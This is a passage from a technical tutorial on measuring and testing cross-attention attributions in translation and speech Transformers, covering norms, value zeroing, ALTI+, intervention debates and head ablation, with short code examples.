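Local layers need a different baseline from global ones because they limit attention to a window of nearby tokens. T5Gemma 2 has five local layers for every global layer. Suppose the window covers 512 prefix tokens but leaves the whole source visible. With 1,000 source tokens and 2,000 prefix tokens, the source's equal-score share is 0.33 in a global layer and 0.66 in a local one. An average over both kinds of layer would mostly reflect how many there are of each.

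The paper doesn't specify whether the window also applies to the encoder's tokens. If it does, an input longer than the window should have weights of exactly zero on source tokens outside it, and $n$ and $m$ should count only the tokens that the layer can attend to. Keras and Hugging Face both store each decoder layer's type in the model's configuration. That is safer to use than Hugging Face's general description, in which every other layer uses a window, because this conflicts with the paper's ratio of five to one.

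Ignoring the source columns in local layers would also be a mistake. When Zhang and colleagues kept cross-attention only in the global layers of the test model with separate modules, the average score fell by 1.3 points.

### A published reading

He et al. used a mixed plot to explain why their model translated a sentence correctly when an ordinary Transformer didn't. The German sentence, *zwei minuten später passierten drei dinge gleichzeitig*, means "two minutes later, three things happened at the same time." The Transformer stopped after *three things happened*, leaving out *at the same time*.

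He and colleagues plotted attention in the first decoder layer at the step after *happened*. The Transformer's cross-attention was spread over *passierten* ("happened"), *gleichzeitig* ("simultaneously"), the full stop and the end-of-sentence token. Their own model's mixed attention fell mostly on *gleichzeitig*, *happened* and the current position. They concluded that this focus helped their model write *at*, and that the Transformer's diffuse attention made it end the translation early.

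The mixed plot fits that account, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the same source labels refer to vectors from the last encoder layer in the Transformer's plot and to word vectors with no context in the mixed model's. The Transformer's weight on the full stop and the end-of-sentence token may also be an ordinary attention sink rather than a sign that the model was about to stop.

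The source share needs a baseline too. If every word is a single token, there are nine source tokens and eight decoder tokens at this step, so equal scores would give the source 53% of the weight. The evidence would be stronger if it included how far the mixed head's source share was from 53%, and whether the same pattern appeared in other sentences where only one of the two models left something out.

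## Replacing weights with measured contributions

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by an attention weight. Several methods measure this product, or its effect on the layer's output, rather than the weight alone. They differ in how much of the layer they include.

### The length of the weighted vector

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed the simplest correction in 2020. After the output projection, source token $j$ adds the vector $\alpha_{t,j}W_O^h v_j$ to the decoder's state. Their norm method plots the length of this vector instead of the weight:

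$$\|\alpha_{t,j}\,W_O^h v_j\|$$

For a whole layer, they first add up a token's vectors from all the heads and then measure the length of the sum. In Hugging Face's Marian translation models, both versions take a few lines after the forward pass that returns the weights:

```python
attn = model.model.decoder.layers[layer].encoder_attn
H, d = attn.num_heads, attn.head_dim
v = attn.v_proj(out.encoder_last_hidden_state[0]).view(-1, H, d)
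W = attn.out_proj.weight.view(-1, H, d)
f = torch.einsum("nhd,mhd->hnm", v, W)     # heads, source tokens, vector
alpha = out.cross_attentions[layer][0]     # heads, steps, source tokens
per_head = alpha * f.norm(dim=-1)[:, None, :]
per_layer = torch.einsum("htn,hnm->tnm", alpha, f).norm(dim=-1)
```

The correction matters only if the vector lengths differ between tokens. In BERT, the standard deviation of the length was 22% of the mean in an average head, but in the most variable head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Common words had shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between its rarity and its attention weight. Common words therefore contribute less in BERT, and a heatmap of weights can't show this effect.

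Unlike weights, which sum to one in every row, vector lengths can also be compared between layers. In Kobayashi and colleagues' German-English models, the layer that added the longest vectors had an alignment error rate (AER) of 25.0 with fed-in labels and 83.0 with predicted labels. They left this contrast for future work, but it would be expected if the layer attends to the source word that matches the word just written. The layer that adds the most from the source may therefore be a poor guide to where the next word came from.

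### Two long vectors that cancel

Measuring only the length of each contribution ignores its direction, so contributions that cancel out can still look large. Suppose the decoder's state is $(0, 1)$, the source token *für* adds $(2, 0)$ and the end-of-sentence token adds $(-2, 0)$. Both additions have length 2, so a plot of norms shows two strong contributors. But they sum to zero, so the output is still $(0, 1)$ if we ignore normalisation.

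Together the two tokens add nothing to the output, but removing only one would change it a lot. Without *für*, for example, the output would be $(-2, 1)$. A single score per token can't represent both the effect of removing one token and the effect of removing the pair.

Cancellation can also make the weights ambiguous. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that if a sequence has at least two more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries, infinitely many sets of attention weights give the same output. They subtracted the part of the weights that cancels out and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak on the separator token.

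The proof concerns self-attention, but it depends only on the weighted sum, so it also applies to cross-attention. With 64-entry value vectors, as in BERT, the proof applies to a recording with hundreds of positions but not to a 20-token sentence.

### Blanking one value vector

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced value zeroing, which measures how much a layer's output changes when one token's value vector is set to zero. The method can be applied to cross-attention.

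1. Run the model and store the decoder layer's output at every step.
2. Set one source token's value vector to zero in every head of that layer, leaving the attention weights as they were.
3. Run the layer again, including its residual connections, normalisation and feed-forward network (the part of the layer that transforms each position separately).
4. Measure the cosine distance between the new output and the stored one at each step. This distance is zero if the two vectors point the same way and grows as their directions diverge.
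5. Repeat for every other source token.

Deleting the token from the layer's input would be simpler, but it would also remove the token's key. The softmax would then spread the deleted token's weight over the remaining tokens, so the test would no longer apply to the attention pattern in the plot.

The main gain over norms comes from including the feed-forward network, which holds most of an encoder's parameters and can amplify or suppress what attention has just added.

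Value zeroing doesn't solve the problem of cancellation. In the example above, again without normalisation or a feed-forward network, blanking *für* turns $(0, 1)$ into $(-2, 1)$, a cosine distance of 0.55. Blanking the end token gives the same distance. Only blanking both at once shows that the pair adds nothing, so two high-scoring tokens are worth testing together.

The original tests used encoder-only language models. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) extended both norms and value zeroing to encoder-decoder speech recognition models. Mohebbi (2025), in *Quantifying Context-Mixing in Speech Transformers*, gives working code for all three kinds of attention in Whisper. A spoken word covers many encoder positions, so the code blanks all of a word's positions at once and averages over them where necessary. One of the test sentences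 is *On y trouve un aéroport* ("there is an airport there"). The verb *trouve* sounds the same as its plural *trouvent*, so the model has to use the word *on* to spell it correctly.

Mohebbi's code divides each row of cross-attention scores by its total, which hides small totals just as rescaling filtered weights does. Printing the total beside each row shows whether the layer used the source at all.

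### Scoring the residual connection as well

Norms and value zeroing compare source tokens with each other, but neither scores the residual connection. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) extended the norm method to cover it. In the encoder-only models tested, the context supplied well under half of the combined length, and the token's own vector supplied the rest.

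Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept this decomposition but replaced the length of each token's vector with its distance from the layer's output. Their method, ALTI, gives a token a high contribution if that distance is small. One reason for the change was that a layer's outputs tend to point in similar directions while the vectors that make them up are more scattered, so direction carries information that length leaves out. Another was that a few entries in these vectors are extremely large, and ordinary length squares every entry, so those few dominate. ALTI therefore uses the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between entries.

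ALTI+ is the version for encoder-decoder models, which Ferrando and colleagues published later in 2022. Once the model has run, the scale of the normalisation step is a known number, so the output of a cross-attention block splits into a sum of vectors:

$$\tilde{y}_t=\sum_j T_t(e_j)+T_t(s_t)+\epsilon$$

Here $T_t(e_j)$ is what source position $j$ adds after the output projection and normalisation, $T_t(s_t)$ is what the residual connection adds, and $\epsilon$ collects the constant terms. If $T_k$ stands for any one of these parts except $\epsilon$, its distance from the output and its contribution are

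$$d_k=\|\tilde{y}_t-T_k\|_1\qquad c_k=\frac{\max(0,\;\|\tilde{y}_t\|_1-d_k)}{\sum_i \max(0,\;\|\tilde{y}_t\|_1-d_i)}$$

The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

Suppose the output $(3, 1)$ is the sum of a source part $(3, 0)$ and a residual part $(0, 1)$. The output's size is $3+1=4$. The source part is at distance $0+1=1$ from the output, and subtracting this distance from the output's size gives $4-1=3$. The residual part is at distance $3+0=3$, which gives $4-3=1$. Dividing each result by their sum, $3+1=4$, gives contributions of 0.75 for the source and 0.25 for the residual connection.

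In the earlier example, where *für* and the end token cancel, the output $(0, 1)$ has size 1 and each token's vector is at distance 3 from it, so both tokens' contributions are zero. The residual connection's contribution is 1. ALTI+ shows that the pair adds nothing, but it doesn't show that removing only one token would change the output.

Partial cancellation has a less obvious effect. Suppose the source part $(3, 0)$ is the sum of vectors from two tokens, $(5, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$:

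| Part | Vector | Distance from $(3, 1)$ | 4 minus distance, at least 0 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First source token | $(5, 0)$ | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Second source token | $(-2, 0)$ | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual connection | $(0, 1)$ | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |

The source as a whole still adds $(3, 0)$, but its share has fallen from 0.75 to 0.50. With two source vectors of $(1.5, 0)$ each, the share would have stayed at 0.75. A low source share in ALTI+ can therefore mean that the source added little, or that the source tokens' vectors opposed each other.

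### Multiplying contributions through the layers

A contribution within one layer links that layer's input to its output. To trace contributions back to the words of the source sentence, ALTI+ uses rollout, which multiplies the contributions along each path through the network and adds up the products. The original rollout used attention weights and assumed that attention and the residual connection always contributed equally. ALTI+ uses the measured contributions of both.

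Suppose one position in the second encoder layer takes 0.7 of its vector from the position of *alles* in the first layer and 0.3 from the position of *für*. If *alles* makes up 0.8 of the vector at its own position and 0.1 of the vector at *für*, its share of the new vector is $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.1=0.59$. Matrix multiplication does this for all positions and layers at once and produces a table $C^{\text{enc}}$, which gives each source word's share of each encoder output.

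In the decoder, ALTI+ takes the residual connection's share of each cross-attention block and divides it among the target prefix tokens according to their contributions in decoder self-attention. If $S^l$ holds the contributions of the encoder outputs in layer $l$ and $P^l$ those of the prefix positions, the source words' shares after that layer are

$$R^l=P^l R^{l-1}+S^l C^{\text{enc}},\qquad R^1=S^1 C^{\text{enc}}.$$

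The first term is source information that earlier layers already placed in the decoder's states, and the second is what the current layer takes from the encoder. Small shares can add up across layers. If the source supplies 25% at every step in every layer, its total is 25% after one layer, 44% after two and 82% after six.

This calculation rests on several assumptions:

- **Proportional mixing.** If *alles* makes up 41% of an encoder vector, multiplication treats anything a head takes from that vector as 41% *alles*. A head's value matrix may instead pick out the part that came from another word.
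- **Fixed attention weights.** The decomposition takes the weights from the actual run as given. A source word that changes where a head attends, without adding much itself, gets no score for doing so.
- **No feed-forward networks.** ALTI+ leaves these out along with the normalisation that follows them. For ALTI, Ferrando and colleagues found that including the second normalisation step made a negligible difference, but they didn't include the feed-forward network itself.
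- **No final softmax.** The calculation stops at the last decoder vector, before the model turns it into probabilities for the vocabulary. The row for *Thank* would therefore be the same if it explained the probability of *Many* at that step, even if the two words depended on different parts of the input.

Leaving out the feed-forward networks may matter less than it seems for identifying which tokens supplied information, because these networks don't move information between positions. But they can still erase or amplify what a token supplied.

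### How much of a word stays at its own position

The encoder part of this calculation measures context mixing, the spread of information between positions. The figures quoted at the start come from this part. On average, the token at the same position contributes 41% of each encoder output in the six-layer German-English model and a little over 47% in the multilingual model M2M, which has twice as many encoder layers. Ferrando and colleagues took the averages across 1,000 German-English sentences.

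These figures change how a column in a cross-attention plot should be read. Suppose a decoder layer takes 60% of its output from the encoder vector at *alles*, and 41% of that vector comes from the word *alles*. The word *alles* then contributes only about 25% of the layer's output through that vector, and the rest of the sentence contributes about 35%.

Brunner and colleagues found much stronger mixing in BERT. A token's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the original one at 30% of positions.

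The gap doesn't show that translation encoders mix less than BERT, because the measures differ as well as the models. Brunner and colleagues used gradients, which measure how sensitive a vector is to a small change in each input token. Almost every token has some effect, and their sequences averaged 58 tokens, so many small effects can add up to most of the total. An even split would give each token 1.7%, so 10.7% is still about six times that. ALTI sets the contributions of distant vectors to zero, which can leave more for the token itself. The gradients also pass through the feed-forward networks, which ALTI omits. Running both measures on one translation model would show how much of the gap comes from the method.

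A word can still be recoverable from a vector when its measured contribution is low. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover the original token from BERT's last layer, and it picked the right one from among the tokens in the sentence 93% of the time. A column label can therefore identify a vector correctly even when most of its content comes from elsewhere. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) estimates the effect of mixing in speech models by comparing cross-attention with two saliency maps, one for the encoder's output and one for the raw input.

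### Comparing the methods by alignment error

Several of these methods have AER scores on the same German-English test set. The table gives averages over five training runs for the best layer, or for the fifth layer in the two rows with only one figure.

| Method | AER, predicted labels | AER, fed-in labels |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Norms | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Norms with residual connection and normalisation | 42.5 | – |
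| Weights with the final tokens masked | 39.3 | 23.5 |
| Masked weights, with heads weighted by importance | 38.5 | 22.1 |
| ALTI+ contributions | 38.8 | – |

With predicted labels, adding the residual connection and normalisation to the norm method didn't help. Replacing length with distance then lowered the error from 42.5 to 38.8, so the improvement comes from how ALTI+ measures contributions rather than from the extra components. The 38.8 covers only the cross-attention contributions in one layer, so it doesn't test the multiplication across layers.

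Masking the final tokens, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà did, is crude but works almost as well as ALTI+. The 0.5-point gap is small compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.3 for ALTI+ and 1.5 for masking. Combining masking with head weighting gives a slightly lower average error than ALTI+.

The mask works because it targets links to the final tokens, which make up most of the errors with predicted labels. Where such a token has a near-zero value vector, ALTI+ also gives it almost no contribution. Both methods then rank the same remaining words. AER considers only the top-ranked word in each row, so finer differences between the methods mostly don't affect the score.

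This may also explain why the mask works better than norms. Norms discount only the final token whose vector is near zero in a given training run, while the mask removes both final tokens.

The mask has drawbacks that AER mostly does not reflect. It prevents a correct link between the final full stops of the two sentences. Someone must also know which tokens to remove, and these may differ in another model. The mask changes only the ranking of the source words, so it does not show the balance between the source and the residual connection. ALTI+ measures that balance and does not need a list of tokens to ignore.

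A lower AER is evidence that a method is plausible, not that it is faithful, partly because AER ignores the size of contributions. A faithful method should show that the source contributes little to *gentlemen* after *ladies and*, but its AER is the same whether the correct German word ranks first with a contribution of 0.02 or 0.90. The mask also improves AER without improving faithfulness, since it deletes weights that the model assigned.

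### Testing the measures by deleting words

Deletion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness. Ferrando and colleagues removed the words with the highest scores and recorded how far the probability of the model's prediction fell. They compared ALTI with the norm method that includes the residual connection and normalisation, using rollout and Euclidean length for both. For BERT on short film reviews, the average fall was 0.300 with ALTI and 0.134 with norms. ALTI also did better in every other combination of three encoder-only models and four datasets. The original version of ALTI, which uses Manhattan length, usually did better still.

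*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports a different ranking. Its test sentences hide a word whose form depends on one other word, as in "The pictures of Martha [do/does] not disgust Anne", where *pictures* determines the verb form. For each word, the test compares the method's score with how much the probability of the correct form falls when that word is blanked out.

| Method | Rank correlation, original BERT | Rank correlation, fine-tuned BERT |
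|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norms | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing did best, but its correlation of 0.31 is still weak. ALTI was roughly level with norms. Each study found its own method the most faithful, using different tasks and tests, and Ferrando and colleagues ran theirs before value zeroing existed. Attention weights did badly in every study, but all the models were encoder-only, so the results don't settle which measure is best for cross-attention.

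### Source contribution during hallucinations

The closest thing to an independent check of ALTI+ is an experiment on hallucinations. A good measure of contribution should show the source's share falling when the model hallucinates.

Ferrando and colleagues caused hallucinations in their German-English model by adding the token for unknown words to the target prefix. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it scored at least 20 BLEU without the added token and no more than 3 with it. During these hallucinations, the source's total contribution fell and the model made little use of the source.

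This supports ALTI+ because the BLEU scores identify the hallucinations without using any contributions. But the experiment changed the prefix, and an unusual token there might raise the prefix's share even when the translation stays correct. Comparing hallucinations with sentences that received the same token but were still translated correctly would separate the effect of the token from the effect of hallucination.

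Ferrando and colleagues saw a similar pattern in M2M without disturbing the prefix. The source contributed notably less when the model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. They suggest that a prefix in a language with little training data may act like a disturbed prefix and push the model towards hallucination, but say that this needs more research. A low source share alone can't confirm this explanation, since relying on the prefix may also be appropriate, such as when the model is completing a split word.

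### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work addresses some of the gaps in ALTI+, though mostly in other kinds of model. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods such as ALTI are typically not tied to a specific predicted token. It examines ALTI-Logit, a successor from 2023 that divides up the predicted token's logit, its score before the final softmax, so the explanation for *Thank* can differ from the one for *Many*. ALTI-Logit also scores the feed-forward networks but doesn't trace those scores back to the input tokens.

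ALTI-Logit has been compared with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the logit backwards through every layer, including the feed-forward networks. ALTI-Logit and the basic form of relevance propagation both treat the attention weights as fixed. The AttnLRP variant also passes part of the score to the queries and keys, so a token can get credit for changing where a head attends.

ALTI-Logit is not yet a replacement for ALTI+ in translation. It was derived for decoder-only models that normalise before each block, and Arras and colleagues extended it to Llama. They decided against adapting it to BERT, partly because BERT normalises after each block, which would require a substantial redesign. The original encoder-decoder Transformer also normalises after each block.

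*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents AT2, a method that treats the attention weights of different heads as features and learns to combine them to predict the effect of removing parts of the input. AT2 matches the quality of methods that need far more computation. This suggests that attention weights contain useful information about what a prediction depends on, even though averaging them equally over heads extracts it poorly.

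Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) made the most direct recent comparison in translation, in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*. They extracted maps of source-target scores from Marian-MT and mBART and fed them into the attention of a smaller model as it translated German, French and Arabic into English. If a map captures how the larger model relates source to target, it should help the smaller one translate. Raw attention, value zeroing and a gradient method that works on a layer's activations gave the largest gains in BLEU. Five other gradient-based methods helped less, and less consistently.

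That result may support raw attention less than it seems to, because the test measures how useful a map is to another model. The maps depend on the complete target sentence, so they can pass on information about the answer that a translation model wouldn't normally have. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained a separate Transformer to reproduce each kind of map. The kinds whose three highest scores per target word it could reproduce accurately also helped translation most, and attention maps were the easiest to reproduce. Raw attention may therefore have done well because its patterns suit another Transformer, whether or not they show what the first model's prediction depended on.

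## Testing a reading by changing the attention or removing the head

Contribution measures describe what a token or head added during an ordinary run. An intervention alters the attention weights or a head's output to test how the prediction changes. In 2019, researchers used interventions to debate whether attention explains predictions, and much of the disagreement was about which changes make a fair test.

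### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions for attention to count as a faithful explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Their models encoded a text with a recurrent network, combined the resulting vectors in one attention layer and predicted a label or an answer, in tasks such as classifying film reviews and answering questions about news stories.

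Neither condition held consistently. With a recurrent encoder, the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradient scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 for an encoder that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect that the correlation is lower with the recurrent encoder because it mixes information from other words into each position.

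To test the second condition, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded how much the output changed. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original attention focused on *waste*. The search found weights that focused on *was*, and the model still gave the review a 1% chance of being positive. For many texts, the new weights were almost as different from the originals as the measure allows.

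This is less surprising in a classifier with two labels than it would be in translation. The output is

$$\hat{y}=\sigma\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j\,(\theta\cdot h_j)\Big),$$

where $h_j$ is the encoder's vector for word $j$, $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from zero to one. Each word therefore affects the prediction through a single number, $\theta\cdot h_j$. If that number is −4.6 for both *waste* and *was*, the model can move all its weight from one to the other and the output stays at 0.01. A recurrent encoder makes such ties likely because it can spread the same evidence over many positions. The main exception in Jain and Wallace's results fits this account. When hospital notes indicated diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because only a few words carried the evidence.

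In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and compared the effect with that of removing a random item. Without rescaling, the layer's output would have shrunk in a way that never occurred in training. Removing the highest-weighted item usually had the larger effect, but in 84% to 90% of documents neither removal changed the predicted label.

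They then removed items from the top of the ranking down until the label changed. Ranking by gradient often required fewer removals than ranking by attention weight. In every model with an encoder, it required fewer on at least 1.6 times as many documents as it required more. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which again points to context mixing.

### What counts as a fair alternative

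Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had treated the attention weights as numbers that could be changed independently of the rest of the model. A trained component computes the weights, and the rest of the model was trained together with that component. Finding new weights separately for each text doesn't show that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

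They proposed four tests, again on recurrent classifiers:

- **Uniform weights.** They trained a model that always gives every word the same weight. On two news datasets its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was within 0.01 of the ordinary model's. Where a model doesn't need attention, its robustness to other weights reveals little about attention in general.
- **Different random starts.** They trained the same model eight times to see how much the weights vary anyway. On one dataset they were fairly stable, but for hospital notes without diabetes they already varied a lot.
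- **A simpler model.** They gave the weights to a small network that sees each word without its context.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions on all texts while keeping its attention as different as possible.

The adversary succeeded to a degree. On long film reviews, one version had an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902, with very different attention. But its weights were much less useful to the simpler model:

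| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Long film reviews | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Original model's | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Adversary's | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The table is good evidence that the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. It is weaker evidence that the original model's predictions depended on those words, since it measures how useful the weights are to a different model. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their adversarial models should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

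Later work questioned the trained adversary too. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that forcing the adversary to repeat the first model's mistakes pushes it towards similar attention, which makes alternatives look rarer than they are. It also points out that very different weights may reflect another valid explanation rather than a deceptive one. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method did not produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Those models may depend more on their attention weights, or the training method may have failed.

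The simple shuffle of the weights is still useful for reading a single plot. If almost any weights would have given the same prediction, the plot can't explain why the model made that prediction instead of another. The attended word may still have mattered, because other positions could have held the same information.

### Changing the weights in a translation model

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, applied the test to translation. Their German-English model was recurrent, with one set of attention weights per output token. They altered the weights at one step, checked whether the model's top-ranked token stayed the same, and restored the original weights before the next step so that an early mistake couldn't affect later words.

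In one sentence the model gave most weight to *verfügbar* when it wrote *accessible*. It still wrote *accessible* when *verfügbar* got no weight and *alle* ("all") got the most.

| Change to the weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them | 33% | 6% |
| Make them uniform | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the highest | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three works | 68% | 21% |
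| Set them all to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Keep only the highest | 71% | 83% |
| Keep the highest, make the rest uniform | 86% | 86% |

For the 68% and 21% figures, a word counts as kept if it survived at least one of the first three changes. Both figures are lower bounds, because other weights might have preserved more words.

For most content words, none of the three changes preserved the prediction, but keeping only the highest weight usually did. This supports reading the highest weight as the source of a content word, at least in this model. That reading is much weaker for function words, because the model still predicted most of them when its attention went elsewhere. The darkest cell in the row for *of* or *the* therefore often doesn't explain why the model wrote that word.

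Many function words still seem to need some information from the source, though not from one particular word. With all weights at zero, the only function words that survived were commas. The last two rows of the table fit this idea, since adding the other source words back uniformly raised the share of function words preserved by 15 points and the share of content words by only 3. However, the decoder never received an all-zero vector in training, so part of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input.

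"Content word" is also a rough category. The model kept *thank* 83% of the time, *course* 87% and *bit* 88%, but *really* only 37%. The first three often appear in set phrases such as *thank you*, *of course* and *a little bit*, so they are easy to guess from the target prefix. The useful distinction is probably how predictable a word is from the prefix, which part of speech only approximates.

The output's end-of-sentence token stayed the same 94% of the time. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention weights are a poor guide to why a translation stops early. This is another reason to be cautious about the explanation from He and colleagues, who blamed diffuse attention when the Transformer left out *at the same time*, although the two models differ in design.

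The test checks only whether the top token stays the same. A token whose probability fell from 0.95 to 0.40 would count as unchanged if it were still the most probable. Serrano and Smith warned of the opposite problem in translation, where the vocabulary is so large that almost any change might alter the top token. Recording probabilities avoids both problems.

### Testing one head

A Transformer has dozens of cross-attention heads, so a reading of one head's plot needs to be tested on that head. The following procedure works for most readings.

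1. **Turn the reading into a prediction.** "This head looks at *alles*" is only a description of the plot. A testable version is that the head supplies the meaning of *alles* when the decoder writes *everything*, so that disturbing it should lower the probability of *everything* and have little effect on *for*.
2. **Fix the target prefix.** Teacher forcing keeps the earlier words the same, so any change at a step comes from the intervention.
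3. **Replace the weights.** Try uniform weights, shuffled weights and a fixed pattern, such as the head's average weights at each position over many sentences of the same length.
4. **Ablate the head.** Set its result to zero, then repeat the test with its average result over many sentences.
5. **Patch the head.** Replace its result with the one from a run on another sentence.
6. **Measure specific tokens.** Record the log-probability of the token that should change and of one that shouldn't, and repeat everything on many sentences and with other heads from the same layer.

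In Hugging Face's Marian and BART models, one short function handles all these changes, because the results of all the heads pass side by side into the output projection:

```python
attn = model.model.decoder.layers[layer].encoder_attn
d = attn.head_dim
part = slice(head * d, (head + 1) * d)

def swap(module, args):
    z = args[0].clone()     # results of all heads, side by side
    z[..., part] = new      # zero, an average, or another run's result
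    return (z,)

hook = attn.out_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(swap)
logits = model(input_ids=source_ids, decoder_input_ids=prefix).logits
hook.remove()
logp = logits.log_softmax(-1)[0, step]
```

You can test new weights by setting `new` to those weights multiplied by the head's value vectors. Value zeroing instead removes one source token from every head in a layer.

| Change | The token's probability falls | The probability barely moves |
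|---|---|---|
| New weights | The head's choice of source tokens mattered, or the new weights let in harmful vectors | The choice didn't matter here, though the head may still add something useful |
| Zero | The model relied on something the head added, perhaps only a constant | The model didn't need the head, or other heads made up for it |
| Average result | The model relied on something specific to this sentence or step | A constant was enough |
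| Another sentence's result | The head carries something that differs between the sentences | The head carries no such difference, or other parts of the model outweigh it |

Patching is most informative with two sentences that differ in one respect. *Danke für alles* and *Danke für nichts* ("thank you for nothing") have the same structure, and their translations share the prefix *Thank you for*. Let

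$$D=\log P(\textit{nothing})-\log P(\textit{everything})$$

at the next step. Suppose $D$ is −4 when the source contains *alles* and 4 when it contains *nichts*. If patching one head from the second run into the first raises $D$ to −1, that head has moved the prediction by 3 of the 8 points between the two runs. The model still prefers *everything*, so a test that looked only at the chosen word would miss the effect.

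The same function works on Whisper's decoder with audio features as the input. For speech, it makes more sense to move the whole row of weights earlier or later than to shuffle individual positions. One sound covers several neighbouring positions, so a shuffle scatters the head's attention across the recording. Moving the row keeps its shape and tests whether the head depends on the moment it attends to. For patching, the two recordings should have the same timing up to the word that differs.

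### When an intervention misleads

Changing the attention weights can activate a head that was idle. In the earlier example, a head put 90% of its weight on an end-of-sentence token with a near-zero value vector, so its output had a length of at most 0.22. With uniform weights over the same three tokens, the limit rises to 1.34. The prediction may then change sharply because the new weights let in two words that the original weights had mostly kept out, even if the original weights weren't selecting useful words. For a head with a stripe, ablation should therefore come before any change to the weights. If zeroing the head has no effect but uniform weights make the prediction worse, the head was probably idle.

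Zero can be an unnatural output for a head. If the head supplies a fixed bias, removing it may damage predictions that have nothing to do with the plotted source word. Replacing the head's output with its average keeps the bias, but the average of two very different outputs may resemble neither. Patching uses an output the head produced, but combines it with a decoder state from another sentence. It helps to check that the length of the layer's output vector stays within its usual range.

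An ablation that has little effect can also mislead. Suppose two heads each add 3 points to the score of *everything* relative to its only serious rival. The probability of *everything* is 0.998 with both heads present, 0.95 with either one removed, and 0.50 with both removed. Each head looks nearly useless when removed alone, even though together they determine the word. This is easier to see in log-probabilities than in probabilities, and easiest to see when the heads are removed in pairs.

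A backup head, by contrast, adds little in an ordinary run but takes over when another head is missing. Heads within a layer work in parallel from the same input, so with a fixed prefix only later layers can compensate in this way. Readers can find a backup head by comparing the results of later heads before and after the ablation.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that removing a single head can reveal little. They tested a large English-French Transformer with 16 heads in each layer. Removing one encoder head at a time changed the BLEU score significantly for only 8 of the 96 heads, and in 4 of those cases the score improved. They describe a head that can be removed without harm as redundant *given the rest of the model*.

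They then removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. This also had little effect in most layers, but it lowered the score by 13.56 points from about 36 in the last cross-attention layer, and by 1.55 in the layer before it. Because no single head in the last layer was enough on its own, a reading that credits one of them with choosing the next word probably leaves out others that mattered.

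### Pruning heads from a translation model

Pruning removes many heads at once and usually lets the rest of the model adapt. For *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's result by a gate $g_i$ between zero and one. They then continued training a finished model with a penalty for open gates:

$$L=L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_i\big(1-P(g_i=0)\big)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. The gates vary randomly during training, but nearly all end up fully open or fully closed, so the heads with closed gates can be removed.

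The English-Russian model had 48 heads each for encoder self-attention, decoder self-attention and cross-attention. Removing 38 of the encoder heads with the decoder frozen lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. When all three kinds of attention had gates, pruning removed encoder heads first. The last cross-attention heads to be removed were in the decoder's higher layers, while the last decoder self-attention heads were in its lower layers. Voita and colleagues suggest that the lower layers mainly model the target language and the higher layers mainly use information from the source.

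That makes plots from late layers more likely to reflect how the decoder uses the source, but it doesn't validate any particular plot. Some cross-attention has to remain because the decoder has no other access to the source. But a version with only 12 cross-attention heads, 5 encoder self-attention heads and 9 decoder self-attention heads still scored 28.9, down from 29.6.

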